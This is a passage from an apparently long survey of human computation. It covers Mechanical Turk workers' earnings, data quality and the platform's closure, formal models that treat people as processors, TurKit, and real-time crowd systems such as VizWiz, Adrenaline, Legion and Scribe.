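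On Mechanical Turk the requester was the nearest thing to a manager, and the interface showed requesters little more than a worker's number, record and answers. Other businesses can hide labour too, since a shopper rarely meets the person who packed the parcel, but a warehouse has a manager who knows when the packers can't do the job.

### Turkopticon, *Ghost Work* and the case for the platform

Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon as a class project in 2008. It let workers rate requesters and check each other's ratings before accepting a task, which gave them information that Amazon withheld. It grew into a worker-run organisation, and Pawloski became one of its lead organisers in 2020. By Pawloski's count, it collected more than half a million reviews and, in recent years, helped over 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions. Kauffman, another organiser, blames faulty algorithms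 for some suspensions and describes a security rule that could ban members of one household for sharing an internet address.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied this kind of labour on several platforms, among workers in the United States and India, for their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They argued that automation keeps creating small jobs for people, because once software can do one task, companies attempt something harder and need people for the parts that fail. They also found that workers were far less isolated than one would expect from the platforms' design. Workers told one another about good tasks, helped newcomers and kept each other company, all without pay. This cooperation made the platforms work better, but it also meant that requesters could not assume that the workers on a task were strangers to one another.

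Many workers nevertheless valued Mechanical Turk. After losing a job, Pawloski went full time on the platform in 2012 to care for a son with special needs. Pawloski told CNBC, as relayed in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, that people could do the work on a phone and earn meaningful income with flexible hours. Kauffman started in 2015 after an illness made it necessary to work from home, which few employers offered at the time.

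The best evidence that such workers were typical comes from Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research*. In representative surveys of American workers, most valued the platform's flexibility and did not consider requesters abusive. Two co-authors, Jonathan Robinson and Leib Litman, had founded a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, so they had an interest in the answer. Even so, representative samples are better evidence than complaints from organisers or praise from a few satisfied workers.

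Kauffman rejects the claim that workers freely chose low pay, saying there was "no meaningful choice". This is consistent with the surveys, since someone who can't leave the house may prefer Mechanical Turk to every alternative and still have no power to refuse two dollars an hour. Although the surveys are a good argument for keeping such a platform open, they are a weak argument against raising its pay.

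### What workers earned

The most detailed pay data come from Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Earlier estimates mostly relied on what workers said they earned. Hara and colleagues used a browser plug-in, installed voluntarily by workers, that recorded when they accepted, submitted or returned each task. Between September 2014 and January 2017, it logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers.

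Hara and colleagues found that the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures count the time from accepting a task to submitting it, which can overstate working time because workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them. When the researchers merged the overlapping periods, the median rose to $2.11. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks, it was $1.99.

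Typical hourly pay was low even when more experienced workers counted the most, although some individuals earned much more. Half of the sample logged about six hours or less, so the median wage could reflect beginners' pay. But the average worker earned $95.96 in 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour, and this figure gives the most weight to the people who worked longest. Merging the overlapping periods raises it to about $2.60.

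The average requester, however, paid $11.58 an hour. The two averages differ because the requesters who paid least posted much more work. One requester accounted for 405,709 of the logged tasks, while 3,667 requesters posted only one each. Copying out text from images, one of the most common jobs, paid a median of $1.13 an hour, while evaluating videos paid $10.30. Finding good requesters therefore mattered a great deal, which helps explain why workers put so much effort into rating them.

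Hara and colleagues also measured unpaid time. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in recorded, far less than the complaints might suggest. But workers may have avoided rejection by giving up on doubtful tasks, since a poor approval rate could shut them out of future work. They returned 12.8% of tasks, and these took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours logged. The hours spent on returned tasks probably overstate the wasted effort. The median returned task took 28 seconds and the mean over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for much of the time, and some of those probably sat in a queue while the worker did something else.

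The sample was not random. A plug-in that displays hourly wages presumably attracts workers who care about wages, and they might earn more than others. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey, which Pawloski cites, also found that more than half of workers earned less than $7.25 an hour. A quarter of the workers Pew surveyed got all or most of their income from the platform, according to *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*.

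### Junk answers

Psychologists became some of the platform's most enthusiastic users because they could recruit hundreds of people in an afternoon. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* recounts that by 2016, nearly half of the studies in top psychology journals included data from Mechanical Turk. In 2018, researchers noticed a surge of careless and nonsensical responses. Many respondents agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Researchers called this the "bot crisis", though at least some of the culprits were people who hid their location online to get into surveys meant for Americans.

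Data quality on Mechanical Turk remained a problem. In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) tested more than 1,300 American workers between May and September 2024. Their questionnaires included five items with obvious answers: two sums, such as 17 − 12, and three statements, such as "A person who has been diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad". Almost everyone got the sums right, but fewer than 20% of ordinary workers answered all five items correctly, compared with at least 90% of "Masters", workers Amazon selected for their past performance.

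Shimoni and Axelrod also asked each question twice in different words and correlated each person's two sets of answers. The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters, but only 0.11 for workers recruited without restrictions in the main experiment. Removing everyone who had failed any of the obvious items raised the latter figure, but it stayed below 0.5.

Many researchers had required an approval rate of at least 95% as a safeguard, but in this study the requirement made no significant difference. Almost every worker met it, probably because requesters so rarely rejected anything. Amazon had designed its reputation system to reward good work, but the approval rate carried little information about who did it.

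Low pay is one explanation for the junk. *Are We The Baddies* (2025) suggests to fellow researchers that "we may be simply getting the data we deserve". A worker paid a few cents per task has good reason to hurry. But Shimoni and Axelrod paid $2 for 21 short items, generous by the platform's standards, and most ordinary workers still failed. Better pay from one researcher is apparently not enough when workers have learned to hurry through everything else, or when the money attracts people the researcher didn't want.

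Majority voting offers little protection against this. If four of five workers answered the dog question at random and the fifth was right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be right only about 61% of the time.

### Workers who asked a machine

By 2023 workers could also save time by using language models. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers did so when asked to summarise abstracts of medical papers. An earlier study had given workers the same task before ChatGPT existed. They trained a classifier to distinguish the human summaries from that study from new ones written by ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' submissions. They also recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed their summaries or pasted them in.

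The upper figure comes from fewer than 50 summaries, so chance alone could move it by more than ten percentage points, but news reports often applied it to the whole platform. Summarising is also the kind of work where a language model saves the most time, and the study could not show how many workers used one to tag photographs. The researchers presented their result as a warning, and Futurism's *Snake Eats Tail* quotes them calling it the "canary in the coal mine".

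Even the lower figure was a problem for human computation. If workers passed their step to software, the requester was paying for a program's answer without knowing which program had produced it. Workers who used the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes would no longer be independent.

### The closing

In July 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from July 30 and said that "Existing users will not be impacted by this change". On August 25, CNBC reported that the service would close. Kauffman recounts that only some workers and requesters saw the banner announcing this, and that most workers she met heard the news from one another. Amazon's email followed two days later, and the service closed on September 30. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last submissions,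 after which approval was automatic.

Amazon attributed the decision to "an assessment" in the banner and gave no other reason. It has not published a recent count of active workers. The figure of 500,000 in much of the coverage comes from Amazon's product documentation.

Workers and researchers had their own explanations. Pawloski believes that Amazon had been withdrawing its investment for years while competitors took the market. Robinson, in *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*, blames poor data and neglect. He writes that Amazon repeatedly contacted his company about solving the quality problem together, but that more than a year would pass between conversations. Thousands of researchers ran daily studies with the company's Mechanical Turk tools at the peak, but by 2026 the number had fallen to single digits per day. Gordon (2026), in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era*, points to weak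 vetting and to the one-cent minimum price, which encouraged workers to rush.

Robinson and Gordon both work for companies that sell alternatives, but Shimoni and Axelrod's results support what they say about quality. Bad survey data can explain why psychologists left, but it explains less about the companies that wanted labels, because they could check workers' accuracy using examples with known answers. Many of those companies had moved to specialised labelling firms, and by then software could do many of the original tasks. Amazon has not confirmed any of these explanations. Some demand remained to the end. Pawloski told CNBC that insurance and travel companies still relied on the service and were scrambling to replace it.

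## Formal models and taxonomies of people as processors

By 2010 researchers had built games, paid tasks and CAPTCHAs that used people as processors, but had no common way to compare them. Some responded by developing taxonomies, while others tried to extend complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem needs, to computations that include people.

### Six dimensions and a genome

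Quinn and Bederson classified systems along six dimensions. *Motivation* is why people take part, and *quality control* is how a system catches mistakes and cheating. A third dimension is *aggregation*. *Human skill* is the ability a system draws on, such as recognising objects. *Process order* is the order in which the computer, the worker and the requester act. The requester is whoever uses the result, such as a person searching for an image. *Task-request cardinality* is how many workers serve how many requests.

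The table places three systems in this scheme. VizWiz is a phone app that lets blind people photograph something and have workers on Mechanical Turk answer a question about it, such as which of two doors leads to the men's room.

| Dimension | ESP Game | reCAPTCHA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoyment | Implicit work (part of something people already do) | Pay |
| Quality control | Output agreement | Redundancy | Redundancy |
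| Aggregation | Collection* | Collection | None |
| Human skill | Visual recognition | Visual recognition* | Visual recognition* |
| Process order | Worker, requester, computer | Computer, worker, requester | Requester, worker |
| Cardinality | Many-to-many | Many-to-many* | Few-to-one |

The starred entries follow from Quinn and Bederson's definitions, and the others are their own.

Process order makes the biggest practical difference here. Players of the ESP Game label an image long before anyone searches for it, so it doesn't matter if they are slow, but a VizWiz user is standing in front of the doors waiting for an answer. The table also shows that VizWiz collects several answers without combining them, which presumably leaves the user to decide which one to believe.

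Quinn and Bederson suggested using the scheme to find gaps by picking two dimensions, listing every combination of their values and looking for combinations that nobody had tried. Input agreement, the method behind TagATune, had appeared only in systems that people used for fun, never in paid work. They also knew of no system in which one altruistic volunteer handled one request, and they imagined a version of VizWiz with volunteers trusted enough to make redundancy unnecessary. Be My Eyes, an app launched in 2015, works much like this, connecting a blind person by video to a single sighted volunteer, though this doesn't show that the taxonomy led anyone to the idea.

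The survey's taxonomy can be used to list untried designs, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It describes five motivations, eleven kinds of quality control, seven kinds of aggregation, four process orders and four cardinalities. Even leaving out the human skill dimension, that gives 5 × 11 × 7 × 4 × 4 = 6,160 combinations, far more than the number of systems anyone had built, so most were bound to be untried. Some are impossible; for example, output agreement needs at least two workers, so it can't occur in a one-to-one system.

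Thomas Malone, Robert Laubacher and Chrysanthos Dellarocas had published a broader scheme in 2009, which they called the "genome" of collective intelligence. It asks four questions about each activity in a system:

- What are people doing? They either create something or decide something.
- Who does it? Either a crowd does, or someone in a hierarchy assigns it to particular people.
- Why do they do it? The motives are money, love (which includes enjoyment and altruism) and glory.
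- How do they do it? People can create separately, as in a collection or contest, or collaborate. They can decide as a group, for example by voting, or each for themselves.

Each answer is a "gene", and one system can have several sets of genes. In Linux development, for example, a crowd creates the code collaboratively, and a hierarchy of lead developers decides what goes into the next release. Quinn and Bederson aimed to give each system one value per dimension, so their scheme does not easily accommodate this division of power. The genome has no gene for what the computer does. It also fits reCAPTCHA badly, because visitors type the words to get into a website, which does not count as money, love or glory. The genome suits a manager who is designing an organisation, rather than a programmer who has to decide when to call on people and would find the six dimensions more useful.

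### Counting human and machine steps

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a model that a programmer could use to work out how many questions people will have to answer, which can't be done with a taxonomy. They started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Their *human-assisted Turing machine* can also put questions to a person. They treat this person as an *oracle*, complexity theory's term for a black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step.

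Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), describes several versions of Shahaf and Amir's oracle. In the simplest, the person can decide certain *languages* in constant time. A language is the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes", so the language for the dog question is the set of photographs that show a dog. Other versions pair each language with a function for how long the person takes on an input of a given length, a probability *p* that the answer is right, or a utility function that represents the effect of a reward.

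*Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) represents the work in a computation as a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩. Φ_H is the number of questions put to the person and Φ_M is the number of machine steps, both as functions of input size. Adding the two would be misleading, since one human answer can cost as much as millions of machine steps.

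*Balancing Human and Machine Contributions in Human Computation Systems* (Crouser, Ottley and Chang, 2013) works through an example that it credits to Shahaf and Amir. A machine has *n* items, each with a measurable value *x*. The right label is 1 if *x* is above some threshold *w* and 0 otherwise. The machine doesn't know *w*, but a person can label any item correctly.

Suppose the picture library wants to know which of its 10,000 photographs are too dark to print. Software can measure brightness, but without a person the threshold for "too dark" would be a guess. If a person judges every photograph, the labels are all correct but Φ_H is 10,000. Alternatively, software can sort the photographs by brightness and show the person the middle one. If that one is too dark, so are all the darker ones, and the search continues in the brighter half. Otherwise, it continues in the darker half. Each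 answer halves what remains, so the person answers at most 14 questions. At five cents an answer, the cost falls from $500 to at most 70 cents. Sorting adds roughly *n* log *n* machine steps, which cost almost nothing.

The method needs a quantity that software can measure and that alone determines the answer, and no such quantity exists for dogs. The method also depends heavily on correct answers, because a mistake on the first photograph can mislabel thousands of others. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, the chance that all 14 are right is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Asking eleven workers each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 85%. That takes 154 answers and costs $7.70, still far less than judging every photograph would cost.

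Software can help even when nothing puts the items in order. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward Complexity Measures for Systems Involving Human Computation*, developed the idea into what they called the Human Oracle Model, and the 2017 paper applied it to people who monitor a stream of data for signs of an attack. If a person examines all *k* samples at a cost of *C* each, the total cost is ⟨*kC*, 0⟩. If software first screens out a fraction *s* of the samples as obviously harmless, at a cost of *F* for each sample it looks at, the total becomes:

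⟨*k*(1 − *s*)*C*, *kF*⟩

A filter that rules out 7,000 of the library's 10,000 photographs as obviously free of dogs leaves 3,000 for people. But this measure of cost doesn't account for photographs of dogs that the filter discarded by mistake. Crouser and colleagues define the cost of a problem as the minimum over all correct algorithms. A real filter is rarely correct every time, so a requester would also need to know its error rate.

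### Reductions and AI-complete problems

Shahaf and Amir also wanted to compare problems with one another. Complexity theorists do this by *reduction*, showing that a solution to problem B could be used to solve problem A. Yampolskiy reports an example from their paper, which reduces understanding written language to understanding speech. Given a written question, a program converts it to speech, plays the recording to whatever understands speech, and returns the answer. Understanding speech is therefore at least as hard as understanding text, apart from the small amount of computation needed for the conversion. A reduction in the other direction would need software that transcribes speech accurately, which was much harder to find in 2007.

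Researchers had long called a problem *AI-complete* if solving it seemed to require human-level intelligence in general. Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes problems to which every problem in a much larger class reduces. Yampolskiy defined a problem as AI-complete if a human oracle can solve it and a program can convert every other problem that a human oracle can solve into it in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps in the conversion grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Yampolskiy reports that Shahaf and Amir had already conjectured that commonsense planning, speech understanding and judging a Turing test were AI-complete.

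In a Turing test, a machine tries to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. Yampolskiy argues that taking the test is AI-complete because the judge can pose any problem that people can solve as a question, with the solution as the expected reply. Chess is not AI-complete, since a starting position on an ordinary board can hold only a limited amount of information and so can't encode every such problem.

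The argument about the Turing test has a weakness. Yampolskiy's main version of the human oracle has the combined abilities of every human mind, but a machine can pass the test by imitating one ordinary person. If the judge asked it to prove a hard theorem, it could reply that it was bad at mathematics and still pass. Yampolskiy also defines an oracle that gives the average human answer. The reduction works better with this oracle, but the class of problems is then much less impressive.

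Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, defined the term more loosely. A problem is AI-complete if the methods that produced a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that requires intelligence, even if the first solver can't be reused directly. Later progress fits this version better. Machine translation used to appear on lists of AI-complete problems, and for years translation programs were useful but could do little else. But researchers later used the transformer, a network design introduced for translation in 2017, to build systems that answer questions and write programs.

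Shahaf and Amir hoped their theory would make it easier to measure progress in AI without a separate yardstick for each problem. Their paired measures of human and machine work offer something like this. For any job, if a new program needs 3,000 human answers where 10,000 were needed before, software has replaced 70% of the human answers.

### TurKit and the problem of waiting

An oracle answers in one step, but a worker on Mechanical Turk could take hours, which made programs with human steps awkward to write. If a bug or a computer restart stopped a script halfway, running it again would post and pay for the same tasks a second time. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) reports that requesters used Mechanical Turk almost exclusively for large batches of independent tasks, although the platform could support processes in which workers built on one another's answers.

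TurKit is a toolkit for writing such processes as ordinary JavaScript programs. The programmer marks every costly step with the word "once", and TurKit stores the result in a database when the step succeeds. If a worker hasn't answered yet, the script crashes by design, and TurKit later reruns it from the beginning. Each rerun reads the stored results instead of repeating the completed steps, so the script gets back to where it stopped almost immediately and at no cost. Little and colleagues called this *crash-and-rerun programming*.

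A script can sort photographs A, B and C from worst to best with quicksort, which picks one item at random and compares all the others with it. On the first run, the script picks B, posts the question "Which is better, A or B?", finds no answer and crashes. On a later run, it retrieves its stored choice of B, collects the worker's answer, posts the same question about C and B, and crashes again. The random choice must be marked with the word "once", even though it costs nothing, because a rerun might otherwise pick C and make comparisons that don't match the stored answers.

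Because the results are saved, a programmer can fix a mistake in the later part of a script and carry on without paying for the earlier part again. The "fork" command lets a script post several tasks at once instead of waiting for each in turn. The script must reach its marked steps in the same order on every run. TurKit warns the programmer when it detects a change in the order, but it can't detect every swap. In TurKit's first year, 20 scripts used it to post almost 30,000 tasks.

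TurKit made a call to a person look like a function call, as Amazon had promised, by keeping the first answer. A worker who compared the same two photographs again the next day might choose differently, but the program would still use the first choice.

### How people differ from processors

Reeves and Sherwood (2010), in *Five design challenges for human computation*, questioned the analogy itself. They had helped study EyeSpy, a phone game in which players tagged places in their city with photographs or text. Other players earned points by finding those places. Over three weeks, 18 players produced 257 photographs and 197 text tags. In a follow-up test, people found their way significantly better with the players' photographs than with Flickr photographs of the same area.

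Some players at first misunderstood the game's purpose because its name reminded them of the children's guessing game. They wrote cryptic riddles, but soon stopped because the scoring favoured places that others could find. Unlike a processor, which runs the same instructions whatever the program is called, these players used the name to guess what the designers wanted.

The photographs were useful because players considered which routes other people would take and which landmarks any local would know. One player chose pictures with students in mind. Players had this knowledge from living in the city, and the designers could not have written it into the instructions. Local knowledge can also cause trouble when workers come from different places. Reeves and Sherwood mention the manji, a symbol that marks temples on Japanese maps and that many people elsewhere would label a swastika.

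People also change as they work. Players of EyeSpy lost interest once they had tagged the obvious places nearby. Foldit players become more skilled with practice, which is a reason to keep them. In the ESP Game, experienced players may learn to exploit the rules, so Reeves and Sherwood suggest that steady turnover could be an advantage.

Biases that workers share are harder to manage because the question itself can cause them. In *The dot-guessing game*, Horton (2012) asked people whether an image contained more or fewer dots than a randomly chosen number, and then asked them to guess how many there were. The random number strongly influenced their guesses. If a requester shows everyone the same number, averaging more guesses won't remove the error, but showing each worker a different number, or none, would.

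Horton also let people choose between a fixed payment and one that rewarded good work. Those who chose the reward did no better. This is some evidence against a model in which a worker's performance simply rises with pay, but it doesn't prove that rewards never help, because people selected their own contracts.

Reeves and Sherwood conclude that designers should not treat people and algorithms as interchangeable components. They write that algorithms are generally deterministic and have known limits on running time, and that a programmer can inspect how an algorithm reached its output. People's contributions are unpredictable, and the researchers could not forecast how much content EyeSpy's players would create. Quinn and Bederson had a related worry that the field tended to represent workers as "faceless computational resources".

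People's unpredictability alone is a weak objection to modeling them as processors. Quicksort makes random choices too, and engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Shahaf and Amir's oracle already allows for slow answers, wrong answers and rewards. The riddle and dot tasks are stronger evidence against the analogy, because their design changed how people answered. The model treats *p* as a property of the person, but *p* also depends on the name of the game, the wording of the question and whatever else is on the screen.

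Crouser and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions, such as a constant cost for every human answer, are "overly naive", but argue that simple assumptions make the difference between two algorithms easier to see. This is a good defence when the difference is large. The search for the brightness threshold needs 14 answers instead of 10,000, so it would take less time in total even if each answer took 700 times as long, which is a greater slowdown than boredom could plausibly cause. But when one workflow needs only 20% fewer answers than another, tiredness or a confusing question could easily cancel the advantage.

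The defence also fails if the model omits the factor that matters most. An oracle answers from the input alone, so the model can't represent a person who needs to ask for more information first, as Crouser and colleagues noted in 2013. Counting questions also doesn't show how much context each one contains. Splitting a handwritten form into separate fields looks harmless in the model, even though workers lose context.

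### What the theory was used for

The analogy between people and processors was useful to programmers. *Micro perceptual human computation for visual tasks* describes a graphics program that has to determine which way a surface in a picture is facing. The program passes a list of points to a function, "human processors" supply the direction at each point, and software fills in the rest of the surface. Chen, Wang and colleagues analysed the ESP Game mathematically, proposed a measure of its output called "system gain", and used the analysis to choose which images to show.

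The more general theory was used mainly to describe systems that already existed. For the 2017 paper, Crouser and colleagues surveyed 71 papers on visual tools for cybersecurity and identified 45 whose main contribution was a system. Most of these fell into two classes, depending on whether people only confirmed or rejected the software's warnings or also had to act on them. The researchers used the Human Oracle Model to write a cost formula for each class. But the paper's formula for a person searching through documents multiplies the cost of judging one document by the cost of deciding whether the search is complete. It should add them, and anyone who had put real costs into the formula would probably have noticed the mistake.

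In 2011, Law and von Ahn listed which classes of problems human computation can solve efficiently as one of the field's open questions. The question attracted little work, perhaps because the answer rarely affected what a requester did. Complexity theory is most useful when it shows that one method needs far fewer steps than another as the input grows. In most human computation, each photograph or sentence needed its own answer, so the number of questions grew in direct proportion to the input whatever the programmer did. Savings came from cheaper answers, fewer votes and clearer instructions, which the theory treats as constants.

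Requesters also had to measure those constants for each new task. Crouser and colleagues point out that models for buying training labels usually assume a known cost function, which is seldom available in practice. A small, cheap trial showed how long workers took, how often they agreed and whether they had understood the task. Little's later thesis on TurKit accordingly treats designing interfaces for workers as a challenge alongside the technical problem of slow answers. Counting human steps was more useful in databases, where software had to choose between several plans for the same query before paying anyone.

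## Real-time crowds inside interactive software

TurKit let a program wait hours for a worker's answer, but users will rarely wait that long. *Crowds in Two Seconds* (Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, 2011) cites usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's estimate that people lose focus on an exchange with a computer after about ten seconds. At the time, the fastest crowd-powered services took about a minute to return one unchecked answer, and systems with several steps took 22 minutes or more.

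Part of the delay in getting an answer from a crowd is the time before a worker notices and accepts the task. The worker then needs time to do it, and if the software takes a vote among several workers, it also has to wait for the slower ones. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers built a series of systems that shortened these delays.

### VizWiz and early recruitment

VizWiz, an app that answers blind people's questions about photographs, shortened the wait for workers by recruiting them early (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, *VizWiz*, 2010). The user takes a picture and speaks a question, and the phone reads out answers as they arrive. A program called quikTurkit starts recruiting on Mechanical Turk when the user begins taking the picture. Users needed 78 seconds on average to take the picture, record the question and send it, so some workers could already be available when the question arrived.

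Workers who arrived early answered questions from previous users. Each worker had to answer three questions, and the server always assigned the one with the fewest answers, so a new question went to the front. To attract workers, quikTurkit posted up to 64 times as many tasks as it needed, under two titles and at three prices, which kept its postings near the top of the list of new tasks. This worked for one requester but would fail if every requester did it.

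Eleven blind iPhone users tried VizWiz for a week and asked 82 questions, most often about colours. The first answer took 133 seconds on average and was correct for 71 questions (87%). By the third answer, every question had a correct one. Correct answers include accurate explanations of why a photograph was unusable. Only 55 questions could be answered from the photograph. Nine photographs were too dark and 17 were too blurry. Each question cost about 7 cents and received 3.3 answers on average.

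Three of the participants then asked 15 more questions in one day, while quikTurkit kept about eight workers busy around the clock. The average wait for a correct answer fell to 27 seconds. The workers cost $4.67 an hour, or $112 for the day, which comes to about $7.50 a question. They could have produced about 700 answers an hour, and each would then have cost less than a cent, so a fast service was affordable only if many people shared it.

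Bigham and colleagues also tried using a person for just one step. A user looking for a particular cereal box photographed the whole shelf, a worker outlined the right box, and the phone guided the user towards it with sounds. Researchers acted as the workers. Seven participants found the right box at the first attempt in 12 of 21 trials, while a talking barcode scanner led them to it every time. The software was probably the weak point, since it had to recognise the box in blurred and tilted close-ups.

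### Paying people to wait

quikTurkit kept workers available by paying them to repeat old work. Bernstein and colleagues instead paid workers a *retainer* to be on call. A worker accepts the task in advance, leaves its browser tab open and earns half a cent to a cent a minute while doing other things. When a user needs help, the worker hears a chime and sees an alert.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the retainer with a simple job, clicking on all the verbs in a paragraph. For waits of less than ten minutes, 46% to 61% of workers answered the alert within two seconds and 69% to 84% within three. With waits of up to half an hour, only half of the workers ever came back. In a second experiment with waits of up to ten minutes, a three-cent bonus for answering within two seconds raised the share who did so from 25% to 61%.

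The retainer allowed several workers to be present at once, and Adrenaline used this to speed up the work itself. It is a phone camera that records a ten-second video and asks workers to find the best frame. Each worker moves a slider along the video without seeing the other sliders. When at least a third of the workers have stayed within the same quarter of the video for two seconds, the software cuts the video down to that quarter for everyone. It repeats this three or four times until one frame is left. Bernstein and colleagues called the method *rapid refinement*.

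Twenty-four participants each submitted three videos and later rated the frames that different methods had chosen.

| Method | Median delay | Average rating (out of 9) | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid refinement | 11.6 s | 5.8 | 22¢ |
| First choice from five workers | 13.6 s | 5.9 | 22¢ |
| Workers choose, then others vote | 41.9 s | 6.6 | 53¢ |
| Professional photographer | not measured | 6.4 | not given |
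| YouTube's frame-selection software | not measured | 4.9 | not given |

The retainer accounts for most of the speed. Taking the first worker's choice was only two seconds slower than rapid refinement, and the photographs were about as good. Rapid refinement mainly made the wait more predictable, with a standard deviation of 4.3 seconds instead of 9.8. The separate vote produced the highest-rated photographs but took half a minute longer, so checking the work took longer than doing it. Ratings varied widely, so the differences in quality are less certain than the differences in speed.

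### How many workers to keep on call

A service has to keep enough workers on call that users can usually find one free, without paying for many who sit idle. Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, treated this as a problem that telephone engineers had already solved. Erlang's loss formula predicts how often callers get a busy signal because all of an exchange's fixed number of lines are in use.

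Suppose the software tries to keep *c* workers on call. Each request takes one worker out of the pool, and the software immediately starts looking for a replacement. An empty place in the pool corresponds to a busy telephone line. If all *c* places are empty, the next user has to wait while the software recruits someone. The load, *ρ*, is the average number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to fill one empty place. The probability that a request finds nobody free is:

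(*ρ*ᶜ/*c*!) / (1 + *ρ* + *ρ*²/2! + … + *ρ*ᶜ/*c*!)

If a request arrives once a minute on average and it takes a minute to find a replacement, the load is 1. With four workers on call, the probability is:

(1/24) / (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 1/65 ≈ 1.5%

On average, about three of the four places are filled. At half a cent a minute each, the waiting workers cost about 1.5 cents a minute, or 1.5 cents a request. If requests arrive only once an hour, a single worker on call gives almost the same reliability, with a 1.6% chance of finding nobody. But that worker waits nearly an hour for each request, which costs about 30 cents, or 20 times as much per request.

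Services could save money by sharing workers. Four services with a load of 1 each would need 16 workers on call if they kept separate pools of four. One shared pool with a load of 4 would need only nine, with a slightly lower risk that no worker is available, because the services are unlikely to be busy at the same moment. Bernstein and colleagues proposed that a platform like Mechanical Turk run such a pool for all its requesters.

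The 1.5% is too optimistic for a real service, because 10% to 20% of workers on retainer never answered the alert. The software can call a second worker when the first doesn't respond, but this adds a few seconds. Each request in the example also needs only one worker, while Adrenaline called on five. The formula requires requests to arrive independently of one another, although Bernstein and colleagues write that it holds however requests and recruits arrive. Their claim is true only of the time it takes to find recruits. If a news report leads dozens of people to try an app in the same minute, four workers will not be enough.

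Software can also call workers back just before it expects a request. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with a game in which workers had to click a mole as soon as it appeared. Workers who had already answered the alert and were looking at a "Loading" screen typically began moving the mouse half a second after the mole appeared, compared with about 1.4 seconds when the alert and the mole came together.

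### Several people at one set of controls

Answering a question about a photograph takes one step, but driving a robot takes many, each depending on the last. Legion let a crowd do such tasks through existing software. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues describe the system in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011). A user draws a box around part of the screen, explains the task and offers a price. Workers see live video of that area and press keys or click. Legion then has to select whose input to pass to the software.

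Lasecki and colleagues compared five rules by having workers steer a small wheeled webcam around obstacles to a tea kettle a few feet away. They made ten runs with each rule and stopped any run that reached ten minutes. Three students in the lab, who controlled the robot directly, took 46 seconds on average.

| Rule | Whose input counts | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker's | 4 of 10 | 56 s |
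| Mob | Everyone's, in order of arrival | 8 of 10 | 206 s |
| Vote | The most popular input in each second | 8 of 10 | 232 s |
| Active | One random worker's, until that worker stops | 10 of 10 | 166 s |
| Leader | The worker who has agreed most with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 s |

Under the leader rule, Legion compares the mix of keys that each worker has pressed with the mix that the whole crowd has pressed. The result is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Every second, Legion updates the worker's weight:

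new weight = *α* × old weight + (1 − *α*) × similarity

Here *α* is a number below 1 that determines how much past agreement counts. The worker with the highest weight controls the robot for the next second.

Voting did poorly because the moves that win each vote may not form a coherent plan. If some workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a small change in who is voting can turn the robot back halfway and drive it into the obstacle. In a second task, workers copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet and could reasonably fill in the cells in any order. The leader and active rules each succeeded in nine of ten runs, while voting failed every time.

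Most of the solo runs failed because the worker left. Under the active rule, which is otherwise almost the same, someone else takes over when this happens, and every run succeeded. The crowd was therefore useful mainly as a source of replacements. Choosing the replacement by agreement instead of at random saved time with the robot, but the difference on the spreadsheet was too small to rule out chance.

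Workers earned 5 cents for a completed task and up to 10 cents more for speed and agreement. In a separate test, the delay between Legion showing a letter and receiving the matching key press averaged 0.85 seconds. Several workers emailed to say that the software they were controlling didn't seem to follow their instructions, although the page showed them when Legion had followed the crowd instead.

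### Merging what several people type

Legion chose one person's input at a time, while Legion:Scribe, or Scribe, combined everyone's to produce live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Professional stenographers charged $120 to $200 an hour and had to be booked in advance, and speech recognition made too many mistakes when the speaker was unfamiliar or the microphone was far away. People speak at about 141 words a minute on average, which is faster than most people can type, but several people can keep up by each typing a different part.

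Lasecki, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Real-Time Captioning by Groups of Non-Experts*, first gave each worker a different piece of the audio. This made the workers slower, because they needed time to get into the flow of the speech. In the final design, everyone hears the whole lecture, but the volume rises for four seconds and then falls for six, at different times for different people. Workers concentrate on the loud parts and can still follow the rest. In one lecture, they typed 55% of the words in their loud periods and 23% of those in the quiet periods.

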